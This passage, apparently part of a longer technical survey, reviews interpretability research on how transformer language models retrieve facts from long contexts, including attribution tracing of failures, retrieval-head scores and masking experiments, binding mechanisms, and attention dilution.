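Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on SQuAD v2, a dataset of questions about short passages in which annotators have marked the answer. For questions that Mixtral 8x7B answered correctly, AttnLRP gave the highest relevance to a token in the marked answer 96% of the time. The figure was 5% for attention rollout, close to the 3% for random scores. It was 50% for CP-LRP, an older variant that treats attention weights as constants and sends all relevance through the values. On another model, Flan-T5-XL, the two variants scored 94% and 91%.

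*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) objects to the equal split between factors. In the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, multiplying 2 by 3 first gives the three numbers relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while multiplying 3 by 4 first gives them 12, 6 and 6. In either order, removing any one of the numbers would change the result by 24. The softmax in a standard transformer fixes the order of the multiplications, so this ambiguity can't arise in the same way. But the example shows that the equal split is a convention and that relevance depends on it.

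You et al. also removed words one at a time from inputs to BERT and compared the effect of each removal with the word's relevance score. On single sentences from movie reviews, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On full reviews, it was 0.26 for CP-LRP and 0.25 for AttnLRP. These results come from one small model, and removing single words can miss information that the text repeats. Still, a correlation of about 0.25 on the longer texts is a reason to test a trace before relying on it.

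### From scores to a graph

According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025), AttnLRP can run as a slightly modified version of the backward pass that computes gradients in training. Multiplying each internal state by its modified gradient gives its relevance, so a single pass scores every position in every layer. These scores show which states mattered, but not which earlier states supplied their relevance.

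Tan and colleagues find the edges into a state by treating its relevance as a new quantity to explain and passing it back to an earlier layer. Doing this for every state would take one backward pass per position for each pair of layers. They reduce the number of passes by running several copies of the text in parallel and tracing a different position in each. With eight copies, an input of 12,374 tokens needs 1,547 passes per pair of layers instead of 12,374.

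They then prune the graph in three steps:

1. They drop states whose relevance is below 0.01 in absolute value.
2. For each pair of layers, they keep the strongest edges that together account for 85% of the total absolute relevance.
3. They drop everything that no longer has a path to the output position.

In long texts, the first step can remove many small contributions that matter together, as can the threshold in information flow routes.

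This graph, unlike the one Rosser and colleagues draw from Stream's masks, includes the residual stream and the feed-forward networks and has signed edges. However, each edge combines everything that happens between two layers, so it doesn't show which head is responsible.

Microsoft claims that *Debug-XAI*, its code for the method, makes graphs for more than 10,000 tokens tractable. The published timings only go up to 1,508 tokens. At that length, eight copies reduce the time from 6.2 to 2.7 seconds, but 16 copies take longer than eight. At 63 tokens, 16 copies are 13 times as fast as one. Storage grows with the square of the length, as it does for attention patterns. At 12,374 tokens and four bytes per entry, a full table of edges between two layers takes about 0.6 GB.

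### Which failures qualified

Tan and colleagues collected failures on four benchmarks. In GAIA2, a model acts as an agent in a simulated environment with apps such as a calendar and a file system. The others test instruction following (IFEval), programming (EvalPlus) and math (MATH).

| Benchmark | Model | Failures | Clean cases | Average input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA2 | Qwen3-4B | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 |
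| IFEval | Qwen3-0.6B | 265 | 20.8% | 54 |
| EvalPlus | Qwen3-0.6B | 270 | 19.6% | 169 |
| MATH | Qwen3-0.6B | 91 | 40.7% | 116 |

A clean case needs two tokens, one of which is the first token where the model went wrong. Four language models proposed this token independently, and human annotators checked the cases where at least two of them agreed. On the three benchmarks with short inputs, at least two models chose the same token in 56–74% of failures, and tokens within three positions of each other in 87–89%. A difference of a few tokens matters because each position has its own logits.

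The other token, the alternative, had to restore the correct course when the researchers substituted it for the wrong one. They looked for it first among the model's ten most likely tokens, then among a stronger model's, and chose one by hand if neither list had one. They also required a logit difference above 1, meaning the model gave the wrong token at least 2.7 times the probability of the right one.

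Most exclusions happened because no suitable alternative existed, which ruled out 68% of the GAIA2 failures. Another 12% were excluded because the output never ended, and 5% because the researchers couldn't identify the first wrong token.

The number of clean cases is not entirely clear. The percentages in the table imply about 55 for IFEval, 53 for EvalPlus and 37 for MATH, but an appendix covering "all 57 clean failure traces" from these benchmarks lists 21, 19 and 17.

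### What the traces revealed

Two annotators examined a heatmap of input relevance for each clean case, then the graph if the heatmap didn't explain the failure. They judged the heatmap sufficient in most cases from IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, but many of the math failures remained unexplained even with the graph. Tan and colleagues show the final shares only in a chart, but their agreement statistics allow a rough estimate. The annotators classified the cause of a failure only if the heatmap or graph had explained it, and in the first round of labeling they did so for 18 of 21 IFEval cases, 12 of 19 EvalPlus cases and 5 of 16 MATH cases. There are no such counts for GAIA2.

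These judgments are fairly subjective. At first, the annotators agreed on whether the heatmap, the graph or neither explained a failure in 71% of IFEval cases and about half of the others. After discussing their definitions, they agreed on 88% of 34 EvalPlus cases. The study had no control condition, such as heatmaps from successful answers, to show how often a reader who already knows the mistake would find an explanation in any heatmap.

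On all four benchmarks, the most common pattern was that the tokens that should have decided the answer had too little relevance. The opposite pattern, too much relevance for misleading tokens, was also frequent in EvalPlus and GAIA2. In one IFEval prompt, the user asked for a travel plan without commas, but Qwen3-0.6B used a comma anyway. The word "commas" should have had negative relevance, since it counts against writing a comma. It did in Qwen3-4B but not in Qwen3-0.6B.

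The same prompt appears in the comparison of methods, where Tan and colleagues favor AttnLRP because it gives high importance to constraint words such as "commas". Both observations can be true if the relevance was high and positive, meaning that mentioning commas made the model more likely to write one. But "underweighting" would then be the wrong diagnosis. The example also shows how hard it is to tell whether a word had little influence on the model or the method failed to detect its influence.

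One graph explains a copying error. The prompt asked Qwen3-0.6B to repeat a request word for word and then suggest product names in double angle brackets. After repeating the request, the model should have opened the brackets, but it wrote "First", the next word of the prompt, apparently because it kept copying. The logit difference between the two tokens was 5.25. The heatmap showed strong evidence for both. In the graph, the brackets were ahead at layer 16, where their absolute relevance rose from 6.7 to 14.0. "First" then made large contributions at the final position in layers 18, 20 and 23, and the brackets did so in layers 22 and 24, but the contributions from "First" had the larger total.

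In a math example, most of the relevance came from the token that marks the beginning of the text, and hardly any from the reasoning in the prompt. Tan and colleagues interpret this as a built-in bias of the model. Their heatmaps wouldn't show such a bias clearly, because the color scale excludes this token. The strongest remaining token always gets the most intense color, even if it accounts for little of the logit difference.

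The researchers also looked for patterns in the graphs of 23 failures that the heatmaps had not explained. Context contributed most in the middle layers, and the largest changes occurred around layers 20 to 26 of 28. They suggest aiming corrections at the last six to eight layers. But without graphs of successful answers, it is impossible to tell whether this pattern is specific to failures. The graphs also did not fall into clear types that could be used to diagnose failures automatically.

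There is little published evidence for long contexts. Tan and colleagues include GAIA2 in their chart of outcomes but show no heatmap or graph from it and leave it out of the structural analysis. Microsoft released the code without data or traces. GAIA2 failures also may not be retrieval failures. The first wrong token is the one that commits the agent to an action that makes the task impossible, such as calling the wrong tool or inventing a file path. The necessary information may have been in the context, or the agent may have planned badly.

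### Larger models and later checkpoints

Tan and colleagues ran larger Qwen3 models on the IFEval prompts that the 0.6B model had failed. The logit difference usually fell, often below zero, where the larger model gave the right token the higher logit. Relevance fell too, and for the instruction part of the prompt it changed from slightly positive to clearly negative. They found similar shifts between training checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Think, with the largest changes early in supervised fine-tuning.

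They regard this as evidence that larger models improve for the right reasons. But part of the result follows from the method, because relevance divides up the logit difference and so tends to fall when the difference falls. The prompts were also ones the small model had failed, so almost any other model would do better on them. Where relevance fell is more informative, but that evidence is mixed. Relevance became more negative for the instructions, as one would hope, but also for the rest of the request and for the text the model had already written.

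### Comparison with other methods

Tan and colleagues compared three methods on 60 failures from all four benchmarks. For each method, they masked the highest-ranked input tokens until the model's top prediction was no longer the wrong token.

| Method | Tokens masked on average | Wrong token displaced | Relevance in top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% | 52% |
| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% | 51% |
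| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% | 44% |

The two LRP variants are nearly equal, and Tan and colleagues say either would work. Because this test intervenes on the input, it is stronger evidence than the annotators' judgments. Tan and colleagues call the displacement rate a "fix rate", but displacing the wrong token doesn't mean the model produced the right one. They also didn't compare the results with masking randomly chosen tokens. Most importantly, masking can test whether a token pushed the model toward its mistake, but not whether the model gave too little weight to another token, which was the most common diagnosis. Testing that would require strengthening the neglected token's influence and checking whether the right answer appears.

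### What the clean cases leave out

Tan and colleagues conclude that contrastive attribution is informative for some failures but "not universally applicable". For GAIA2, the selection kept only the clean cases, which made up 17% of the failures, so the method could have explained at most that share.

The excluded failures probably differ from the clean ones, in which changing one token is enough for the model to finish correctly. Suppose the model in the RULER example writes 67890, and a researcher replaces the "6" with a "1". If the model continues with 2345, it can still reach the target needle, and the failure qualifies as clean. If it continues with 7890, the failure is excluded. The method therefore favors failures in which the model chose between two available answers. It tends to exclude those in which the target's information never reached the output position, which are the most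 important ones to explain in a study of broken retrieval paths.

Tan and colleagues relaxed the requirement on 12 failures by pairing the wrong token with three other alternatives. On average, 7.5 of the ten tokens that most favored the wrong answer stayed the same. This suggests that the choice of alternative isn't critical when a clean one exists, but it doesn't show how the method performs without one.

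Other failures have no single wrong token because small errors accumulate over many steps. Tan and colleagues suggest that future work compare whole phrases or reasoning steps. *Uncovering Why LLMs Fail* (Ding, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares entire generations and reports that failed ones show less checking of the answer relative to the model's commitment to it.

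## Which attention heads find the target and carry it to the output?

Tan and colleagues' graphs combine all the heads between two layers. Other researchers score each head in a model individually by its role in retrieval, then disable the highest-scoring ones to see whether retrieval fails.

### Counting what a head copies

Wu and colleagues published the score that gave retrieval heads their name in 2024. It checks each token of the needle that the model writes in its answer. A head copies the token if, at that moment, it gives its highest attention weight to the same token inside the needle. The head's retrieval score is the share of the needle that it copies:

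score(h) = |g(h) ∩ k| / |k|

Here k is the set of tokens in the needle and g(h) is the set that head h copied. Suppose the needle is "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park", each word is one token, and the model repeats it correctly.

| Token the model writes | Token with the head's highest weight | Copied? |
|---|---|---|
| eat | "eat" in the needle | Yes |
| a | "a" in the needle | Yes |
| sandwich | "sandwich" in the needle | Yes |
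| in | First token of the text | No |
| Dolores | "Dolores" in the needle | Yes |
| Park | "Dolores" in the needle | No |

The head copied four of six tokens, so its score is 0.67. In the last row, it attends to the needle but one token too early, so that row adds nothing to the score. The absolute size of the weight doesn't matter, so 0.05 is enough if every other position gets less.

Wu and colleagues average this score over all their needle tests and call a head a retrieval head if its average is above 0.1. They say in their abstract that under 5% of heads meet this threshold, but their detailed results show about 3% to 6%, depending on the model. Between 45% and 73% of heads never copied anything.

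A head that averages 0.1 might copy the whole needle in a tenth of the tests or a tenth of the needle in every test. To separate these cases, Wu and colleagues also measured how often each head copied at least one token. In a long-context version of Llama 2 7B, 12 heads did so in every test, and in Yi-6B-200K, 36 did. Other heads responded only to certain phrases, such as "eating a sandwich" or "in Dolores Park".

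Long-context training doesn't seem to create these heads. The heads' scores in Llama 2 7B and in its long-context version had a correlation of 0.84, so largely the same heads copied in both.

### Masking the heads

When Wu and colleagues masked the top 20 retrieval heads in the long-context Llama 2, needle-in-a-haystack accuracy fell to 63.6, compared with 94.7 when they masked 20 random heads. When they masked 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, every model they tested scored below 50.

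Masking more heads changed the errors. At first the model retrieved part of the needle, for example the sandwich but not Dolores Park. With more heads masked, it made up an answer, such as going to the beach or visiting the Golden Gate Bridge. Its sentences remained fluent. This progression makes sense if different heads carry different phrases, because the unmasked heads can still carry theirs.

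Wu and colleagues also examined failures that occurred with no heads masked. When the model copied the wrong passage, its retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong part of the text. When it made up an answer, they attended mostly to the first token, the usual attention sink. Wu and colleagues give no counts for either pattern. The patterns are evidence of where these failures become visible, but the cause may lie in an earlier layer that failed to produce a query matching the needle.

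Masking retrieval heads also hurts performance outside needle tests. On questions about recent news articles, masking 50 retrieval heads in a Mistral model lowered the score by 9.2 points, and masking 100 lowered it by 23.1. On math and knowledge questions, masking had little effect when the model answered immediately, but when it reasoned step by step, masking made it overlook facts in the question and perform much worse.

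Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, used such damaged answers for training. Their method, RetMask, generates two responses to each user prompt, one from the normal model and one from a copy with its retrieval heads masked. It then trains the normal model to prefer its own response. As controls, they masked the same number of randomly chosen heads, drawn either from all heads or only from non-retrieval heads. They evaluated the trained models on HELMET, a set of long-context tasks, with inputs of 128,000 tokens.

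| Heads masked for the rejected response | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.40 | 44.73 |
| Random heads, excluding retrieval heads | 47.19 | 45.48 |
| Random heads | 47.04 | 45.86 |
| Retrieval heads | 48.68 | 45.62 |

For Llama, masking heads unrelated to retrieval still produced about a third of the gain. For Qwen, masking random heads worked slightly better than masking retrieval heads at this length, although masking retrieval heads worked better at 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. Based on only four models, Ma and Okazaki suggest that Qwen spreads retrieval over more heads, so the unmasked ones compensate and the two responses differ less.

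Llama improved mainly on tasks that require the model to refer back to documents. Its score for writing with citations rose from 3.09 to 5.25, and its score for ranking passages rose from 13.73 to 18.16. Simple recall was already at 95.13 and hardly changed. Training also raised the retrieval scores of the masked heads by 0.051 on average, compared with 0.001 for the other heads, even though the prompts averaged only 64 tokens. This suggests retrieval heads do similar work in short and long texts.

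### Heads that find evidence without copying it

A copying score considers a head only at the moment the model writes the answer. But a model can locate the evidence earlier, while it processes the question. To find heads that do this, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, measure attention from the question to the documents that contain the evidence:

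QRscore(h) = (1/|q|) · Σ A(h, t → d)

The sum covers every question token t and every token d in the relevant documents, A is the attention weight, and |q| is the number of question tokens. If a question has three tokens whose attention weights on the relevant document total 0.6, 0.3 and 0, the score is 0.3. Using the method requires knowing which documents are relevant, but not the answer. Zhang and colleagues used 70 examples from LongMemEval, a set of questions about long chat histories, and called the top-scoring heads QRHeads.

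In Llama 3.1 8B, masking the top 32 QRHeads caused nearly complete failure on needle tests, while masking the 32 heads with the highest copying scores did much less damage. The two lists shared only eight heads. Two random lists of 32 from the model's 1,024 heads would share one on average, so the two scores are related but identify mostly different heads.

Masking a head disables it at every position, so the experiment doesn't establish that the model finds the needle from the question tokens and relays it to the output. A QRHead may also attend to the needle from the output position, and retrieval could depend on that attention instead. Masking the head only at the question tokens would distinguish between these two explanations.

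Zhang and colleagues also used the attention of 16 QRHeads to rank passages. On LongMemEval, the top ten contained 91.8% of the relevant passages, compared with 85.3% when the ranking used all heads. When given only the highest-ranked passages, Llama 3.1 8B answered over 10% better than with the full text. So in some cases its heads had located the evidence, but the model still didn't use it correctly. The gain doesn't measure how often this happened, because removing the other passages also made the task easier. *DySCO* (2026), a method for generating answers from long contexts, builds on QRHeads and typically selects 1–2% of a model's heads.

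### Heads that write the answer

Both scores measure where a head attends and not what it carries. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, therefore measure how much a head raises the logit of the right answer. Their score, LOCOS, starts with the contribution from a single position j:

φ(j) = α(j) · uᵀ W_O v(j)

Here α is the attention weight, v is the value vector, W_O is the head's output matrix, and u is the vector the model uses to score the answer token. In the example, the answer is "Yuki" and two heads attend to "Eiffel Tower" in the needle. The first has an attention weight of 0.30 but writes nothing in the direction of "Yuki", so its φ is about 0. The second has an attention weight of 0.08 and a φ of 1.3. Ranking the heads by attention weight would put the first one higher.

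A head's full score is the sum of φ over the needle minus the average contribution of an equally long stretch elsewhere. For example, suppose the needle is 10 tokens long in a text of 2,010 tokens. If a head adds 1.5 to the answer's logit from the needle and 4.0 from the other 2,000 tokens, its score is 1.5 − 4.0 × 10/2,000 = 1.48.

Gema and colleagues tested the heads on NoLiMa, a benchmark whose questions share few words with the needle, so the model has to understand the connection. The texts for scoring the heads had 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. To disable a head, the researchers replaced its query with an average query whenever the model generated a token. The head therefore still worked normally while the model processed the text, which makes this a test of reads from output positions. They scored answers by their word overlap with the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match. These are the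 results for Qwen3-8B with 50 heads disabled:

| How the 50 heads were chosen | Score |
|---|---|
| None disabled | 0.401 |
| Copying score, from ordinary needle tests | 0.292 |
| Attention to the needle compared with elsewhere | 0.148 |
| LOCOS | 0.000 |

Disabling random heads never lowered the score below 0.358. Performance on arithmetic and general-knowledge questions remained stable with the LOCOS heads disabled, so these heads are specific to using the context.

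The third row compares the needle with the rest of the text but ignores what the head writes, and this comparison accounts for about half of the improvement over the copying score. In three of the six models, disabling the heads chosen by LOCOS did clearly more damage than disabling those chosen by attention alone. In two models the damage was about the same, and in Gemma 3 27B it was less. Results on longer tasks were also mixed. In Qwen3-8B, disabling the LOCOS heads cut accuracy on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, from 0.55 to 0.08. But in both Gemma models and OLMo-3.1, disabling the heads with high copying scores reduced MuSiQue accuracy more than disabling the LOCOS heads did.

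One objection is that the method is circular. It selects heads that raise the answer's logit, so removing them must lower that logit, whether or not they retrieve anything. Gema and colleagues respond by disabling the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which had little effect. They describe these heads as raising the answer's logit mainly from outside the needle. But in the example above, a head would have to add 100 to the logit from outside the needle to score −0.5, whereas it could get the same score by lowering the logit by 0.5 when it reads the needle. Many of the 50 heads may therefore lower the right answer's logit, and removing such heads should not harm retrieval. The attention-only comparison is a better response, because it selects heads without using the answer, and removing them still causes a large drop.

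LOCOS also scores heads only by what they write directly toward the answer, which may favor heads in late layers. Gema and colleagues checked this by patching and again found the most important heads in the upper layers, but the top-ten lists from the two methods shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma 3 12B. They recommend treating the selected heads as important collectively, without assuming that each one is essential.

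### How a head picks the right item

In the "Yuki" example, a head attends to "Eiffel Tower" but writes a person's name. Gema and colleagues attribute this to the head's value and output matrices. An earlier head may also have already moved the name to that position, which can happen if the name comes before "Eiffel Tower" in the sentence. Several studies of short lists support the idea that heads move information in this way. In "Ann loves pie", for example, the residual stream at "pie" also comes to hold information about Ann.

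Such links, called bindings, allow a model to find the right item among similar ones. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, distinguish three ways to do this:

- The positional mechanism uses the order of the items, for example "the second clause".
- The lexical mechanism looks for the item that contains the word in the question, such as "Ann".
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer token itself.

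The causal mask makes the reflexive mechanism necessary. If the text says "Tim loves tea" and the question is "Who loves tea?", the model can't find "Tim" by looking for a position that holds "tea", because "tea" comes later and can't pass information back. It must first get a pointer to "Tim" from somewhere else, then use that pointer to attend to "Tim".

To separate the mechanisms, Gur-Arieh and colleagues built pairs of prompts in which each predicts a different answer:

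- Original: Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- Second prompt: Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

One experiment ran the model on the original prompt but, just before the model retrieves the answer, replaced the residual stream at the last token with the one from the second prompt. At that point, the residual stream holds the information needed to find the answer but not yet the answer itself.

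| What the replaced vector specifies | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|
| The second clause | jam |
| The clause with Ann | ale |
| The token "pie" | pie |
| Nothing that affects retrieval | tea |

When the list had 20 clauses, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone at the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's answers, and many of the others came from neighboring clauses. There the model relied more on the lexical mechanism if the answer was the last item in its clause, and on the reflexive mechanism if it was the first. The pattern held across nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

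Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether the vector contained a pointer or the word "pie" itself. They replaced it with the vector from a second prompt whose answer, "cod", didn't appear in the original text. If the vector contained the word, the model would have answered "cod", but it didn't. It did answer "cod" when they replaced the vector one layer later, after retrieval.

They then fitted a formula that predicts the model's answers from all three mechanisms. It represents the positional mechanism as a bell curve that is wider in the middle of the list. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the formula scored 0.95 on average, while the standard account, which uses only an exact position, scored 0.44. Part of this difference comes from the curve, which alone scored 0.69, 0.84 and 0.74, depending on the answer's place in its clause.

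RULER's needles have the key before the value, so a model could use the lexical mechanism to find the right number among distractors. If it relied on position instead, it would probably return a neighboring needle's number more often than a distant one's. A researcher could check this from the wrong answers alone. The experiments on the three signals replace the entire residual stream at a single position, so they don't identify the heads that use those signals.

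### Many targets at once or one at a time

Some questions have more than one target. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* compares how models count records scattered through a long text when they answer immediately and when they reason first. The study ranks the heads behind immediate answers, which attend to many records at once, by a broad retrieval score:

B(h) = M · exp(H) / N

N is the number of records, M is the head's total attention to them, and exp(H), where H is the entropy of that attention, is the effective number of records it covers. A head that gives each of four records a weight of 0.1 scores 0.4 × 4/4 = 0.4. If it gives one record 0.4 and the others nothing, it scores 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.1.

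During reasoning, the model lists the records one by one, and other heads attend to the next record just before the model writes it. The targeted retrieval score is the attention these heads give to that record.

The researchers disabled the top heads of each type in Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 E4B, using texts of about 10,000 tokens. Disabling the broad heads changed the immediate count by 54.5% of the true number in Qwen and 24.7% in Gemma, compared with 4.0% and 6.0% for random heads in the same layers. Disabling the targeted heads increased the rate of failing to list the next record by 60 percentage points in Qwen and 80 in Gemma, compared with 10 and 6.7 for random heads. The effect on the final count is less specific, since disabling random heads also increased final-count errors by 36.7 and 56.7 points.

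Reasoning works much better than answering immediately when a model must retrieve many records. In texts of 1,000 tokens, the median accuracy of immediate answers across 12 groups of models was 100% for three records, 30% for ten and 0% for 20. But errors accumulate when a model retrieves records one at a time. If each retrieval fails independently 2% of the time, the model retrieves all 20 records only 67% of the time.

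The route to the answer also changes once the list is complete. When the researchers then set the internal states at the original records to zero, Qwen's accuracy remained at 97% and Gemma's at 70%. When they did the same to the list, accuracy fell to 1% and 15%. The listed items had become relay positions for both models, and their answers no longer depended on the original text. Tracing back from the final answer through only the last pass would therefore lead to the list, and a researcher would have to trace each listed item separately to reach the records.

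Both models also track their place in the list. Copying the state from a later item to an earlier one made Qwen continue from the later item in 24 of 30 trials, and Gemma in 21 of 30. The next retrieval therefore depends on information at the previous item as well as on the records.

### From a list of heads to a path

A list of important heads doesn't show which positions each head moves information between or in what order the heads work. This matters most when one lookup depends on the result of another. Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, studied chains of lookups such as "a = 3. b = a. c = b. c = ?". To answer, the model has to go from c to b, then to a, then to 3.

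Muşat trained small transformers on an abstract version with random vectors instead of words. In one version, the text contains the pairs DE, CD, BC and AB in that order, followed by A, and the model has to follow the chain to E. The model had 24 layers with one head each and no feed-forward networks. Five heads did most of the work:

| Layer | What the head does |
|---|---|
| 14 | Links the two members of each pair, so that the position of B also holds A |
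| 21 | Uses A to find B |
| 22 | Uses B to find C |
| 23 | Uses C to find D |
| 24 | Uses D to find E |

The heads in layers 21 to 24 have to be in separate layers, in this order, because each needs the previous result to form its query. The head in layer 14 has to come first because the others need it to recognize the right pair. Muşat found a head like this one in all three of the other models he analyzed by hand, although the rest of their circuits differed.

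A model can save layers by doing some of the lookups in parallel. While the last position finds B, the position of C in the pair BC can find D, and the last position can later pick up C and D together. Muşat proves a lower limit on the number of layers under simplified conditions, in which a position can attend only to positions that share some of its information, but receives everything they hold. The number of tokens a position has gathered can at most triple in each layer, so n lookups require at least log₃(2n) layers, which means two layers for four lookups, three for up to 13 and four for up to 40. Real models need more because the limit ignores the causal mask and the limited capacity of each vector, and the model above used five layers for four lookups.

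The small models learned the chain only when training rewarded them for every intermediate result, and the lookups then emerged in order, starting with the first. When training rewarded only the final result, none of the models learned even three lookups.

If a model with the five heads above had to output only E, the head in layer 24 would get a high copying score because it attends to E as the model writes it. The other four would score zero, even though the answer also depends on them. Disabling each head in turn would show that all five matter, but it wouldn't show that the head in layer 14 acts at the pairs while the other four act at the last position.

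A path plot provides this information, but plots like the one by Rosser and colleagues don't show whether the heads behind the edges do any retrieval. Combining the two would make their proposed relay through blocks 18 and 19 easier to test. If the relay exists, at least one head should attend from those blocks to the needle, and another head in a later layer should attend from the output block to those blocks. A researcher could then disable the first head only at blocks 18 and 19 and the second only at the output block. If retrieval depends on the relay, either change alone should disrupt retrieval.

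## Why does retrieval fail when the target is in the context?

A model can have working retrieval heads and still fail to retrieve a fact from its prompt. How often this happens depends heavily on what else the prompt contains.

### How often current models fail

Models now normally get near-perfect scores on the plain single-needle test, so evaluators have largely moved on to harder ones. Mai and Attia's (2025) *HELM Long Context* leaderboard includes two question-answering tasks from RULER but none of its needle tasks.

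Developers seldom publish needle-in-a-haystack scores for their flagship models. In May 2026, Zhang, Huang and colleagues checked the official results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1 for *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026). None of the four models' main result tables included needle-in-a-haystack, RULER or any of five other long-context benchmarks. One recent exception is Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026), which claims 92.6% on RULER at 4 million tokens.

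More figures are available for tests with several targets. MRCR hides several nearly identical requests in a long conversation and asks the model to reproduce the response to one of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's launch page from September 2026, gives these scores for the version with eight needles:

| Length of text | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 91.5% | 100.0% |
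| 512,000 to 1 million tokens | 73.8% | 96.3% |

OpenAI ran these tests itself and reports each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort. It has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

Google's results are similarly high on tasks that combine retrieval with reasoning. NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window* reports a score of 95.2% on GraphWalks, a long-context reasoning test, at 256,000 to 1 million tokens. Agent tasks may be harder. In *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 96.0% to 14.7% as the information in its environment grew from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens.

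Researchers can trace paths only in models whose internal states they can access, and most of the models in these studies are much smaller than flagship models and fail more often. *DySCO* tested Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on a task that requires following a chain of links through a list. Their accuracy fell from around 60% at 4,000 tokens to below 20% at 16,000, although both support up to 128,000.

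### When the task moves to the middle

In 2023, Liu and colleagues' *Lost in the Middle* reported that models answering questions from several documents used information in the middle of the text less than information at either end. *DySCO* describes this effect as less pronounced in modern models, citing Qwen3-8B's strong RULER results. But position can still matter a great deal when the surrounding text resembles the task.

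Zhang and colleagues showed this by embedding a grade-school math problem at the end or in the middle of a long text. They filled the rest of the text with similar problems with worked solutions, similar problems without solutions, or unrelated prose. Each condition had 50 problems. The table gives accuracy at 64,000 tokens, first with the problem at the end and then with it in the middle.

| Model | Worked solutions | Unanswered problems | Unrelated prose |
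|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 94% → 0% | 92% → 4% | 90% → 58% |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96% → 8% | 98% → 4% | 98% → 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98% → 98% | 98% → 76% | 98% → 96% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% → 68% | 84% → 30% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% → 96% | 100% → 82% | Not tested |
| GLM-5.1 | 96% → 98% | 100% → 50% | Not tested |

With 50 problems per condition, differences of a few percentage points may be due to chance, but the largest drops are far too big to be. Repeating the MiMo-v2-Flash test with a different random sample gave 12% accuracy in the middle instead of 8%.

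MiMo-v2-Flash had no trouble with a problem in the middle of a text when the surrounding prose was unrelated. Its failure therefore depends on both the problem's position and the similarity of the surrounding text. Qwen 2.5-7B lost 32 points even with unrelated prose, so its weakness is more general.

The models often seem to have answered the wrong problem. Across the five older models, 76% of wrong answers matched the answer to a filler problem when the target problem was in the middle of the context, compared with 22% when it was at the end. When Qwen 2.5-7B was given a problem in the middle of 8,000 tokens of worked solutions, all its wrong answers matched the answer to the last filler problem.

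The experiment is less relevant to retrieval than it may seem because it moves the whole task, including the question. In a needle test, only the fact moves and the question stays at the end. Here the text ends with a different problem, so the model has to work out which problem to solve as well as find the information it needs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that interference from similar questions could explain what they call positional sensitivity.

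Another experiment added a second copy of the problem at the end while leaving the first in the middle. At 8,000 tokens, this brought all nine models to within four points of their accuracy with the problem only at the end. The models could clearly solve the problem, but the second copy made it more recent, more frequent and more prominent, so the experiment can't show which of these changes helped.

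A trace of such a failure might show strong paths from the last filler problem to the output. That would explain where the wrong answer came from, but the researcher would also have to trace why the model selected that problem.

When the question is clear and the target is in the text, retrieval can fail at three points. Attention heads may give the target too little attention, information about the target may weaken before it reaches the output position, or the information may reach that position without leading to the right answer.

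### The target's share of attention shrinks

Attention weights have to add up to 1, so every additional token takes a share away from the target even if it is irrelevant. This is called dilution. Suppose a head gives the target token a score of 8 and every other token a score of 0. The softmax turns these into a weight of

e⁸ / (e⁸ + n)

for the target, where n is the number of other tokens.

| Other tokens | Target's weight | Score needed to keep 75% |
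|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75% | 8.0 |
| 8,000 | 27% | 10.1 |
| 32,000 | 8.5% | 11.5 |
| 128,000 | 2.3% | 12.9 |

In every row, the target gets almost 3,000 times as much attention as any other single token. But by the last row, the other tokens together get nearly 98% of the head's attention. To keep its share from shrinking, the target's score would have to rise with the logarithm of the text's length.

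Similar passages do much more damage than irrelevant ones. Ten distractor needles with a score of 7 each take as much attention as about 11,000 tokens with a score of 0. Adding them to the shortest text in the table lowers the target's weight from 75% to 20%. This could partly explain why similar problems and unrelated prose had different effects in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

*DySCO* measured dilution in Qwen3-8B on a task where the model had to find a path through a graph. The prompt described the graph as a list of links. Each point on the correct path had only one outgoing link, so the model only had to look up the next link repeatedly. *DySCO* added up the attention each link received from QRHeads, which are retrieval heads that attend from the question to the relevant text.

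As the text grew to 32,000 tokens, the model's accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. At most steps, the retrieval heads still ranked the correct link among the top 5%, but the total attention they gave it fell sharply, closely tracking the decline in accuracy. Randomly chosen heads gave the correct link much less attention, and their ability to pick it out declined faster.

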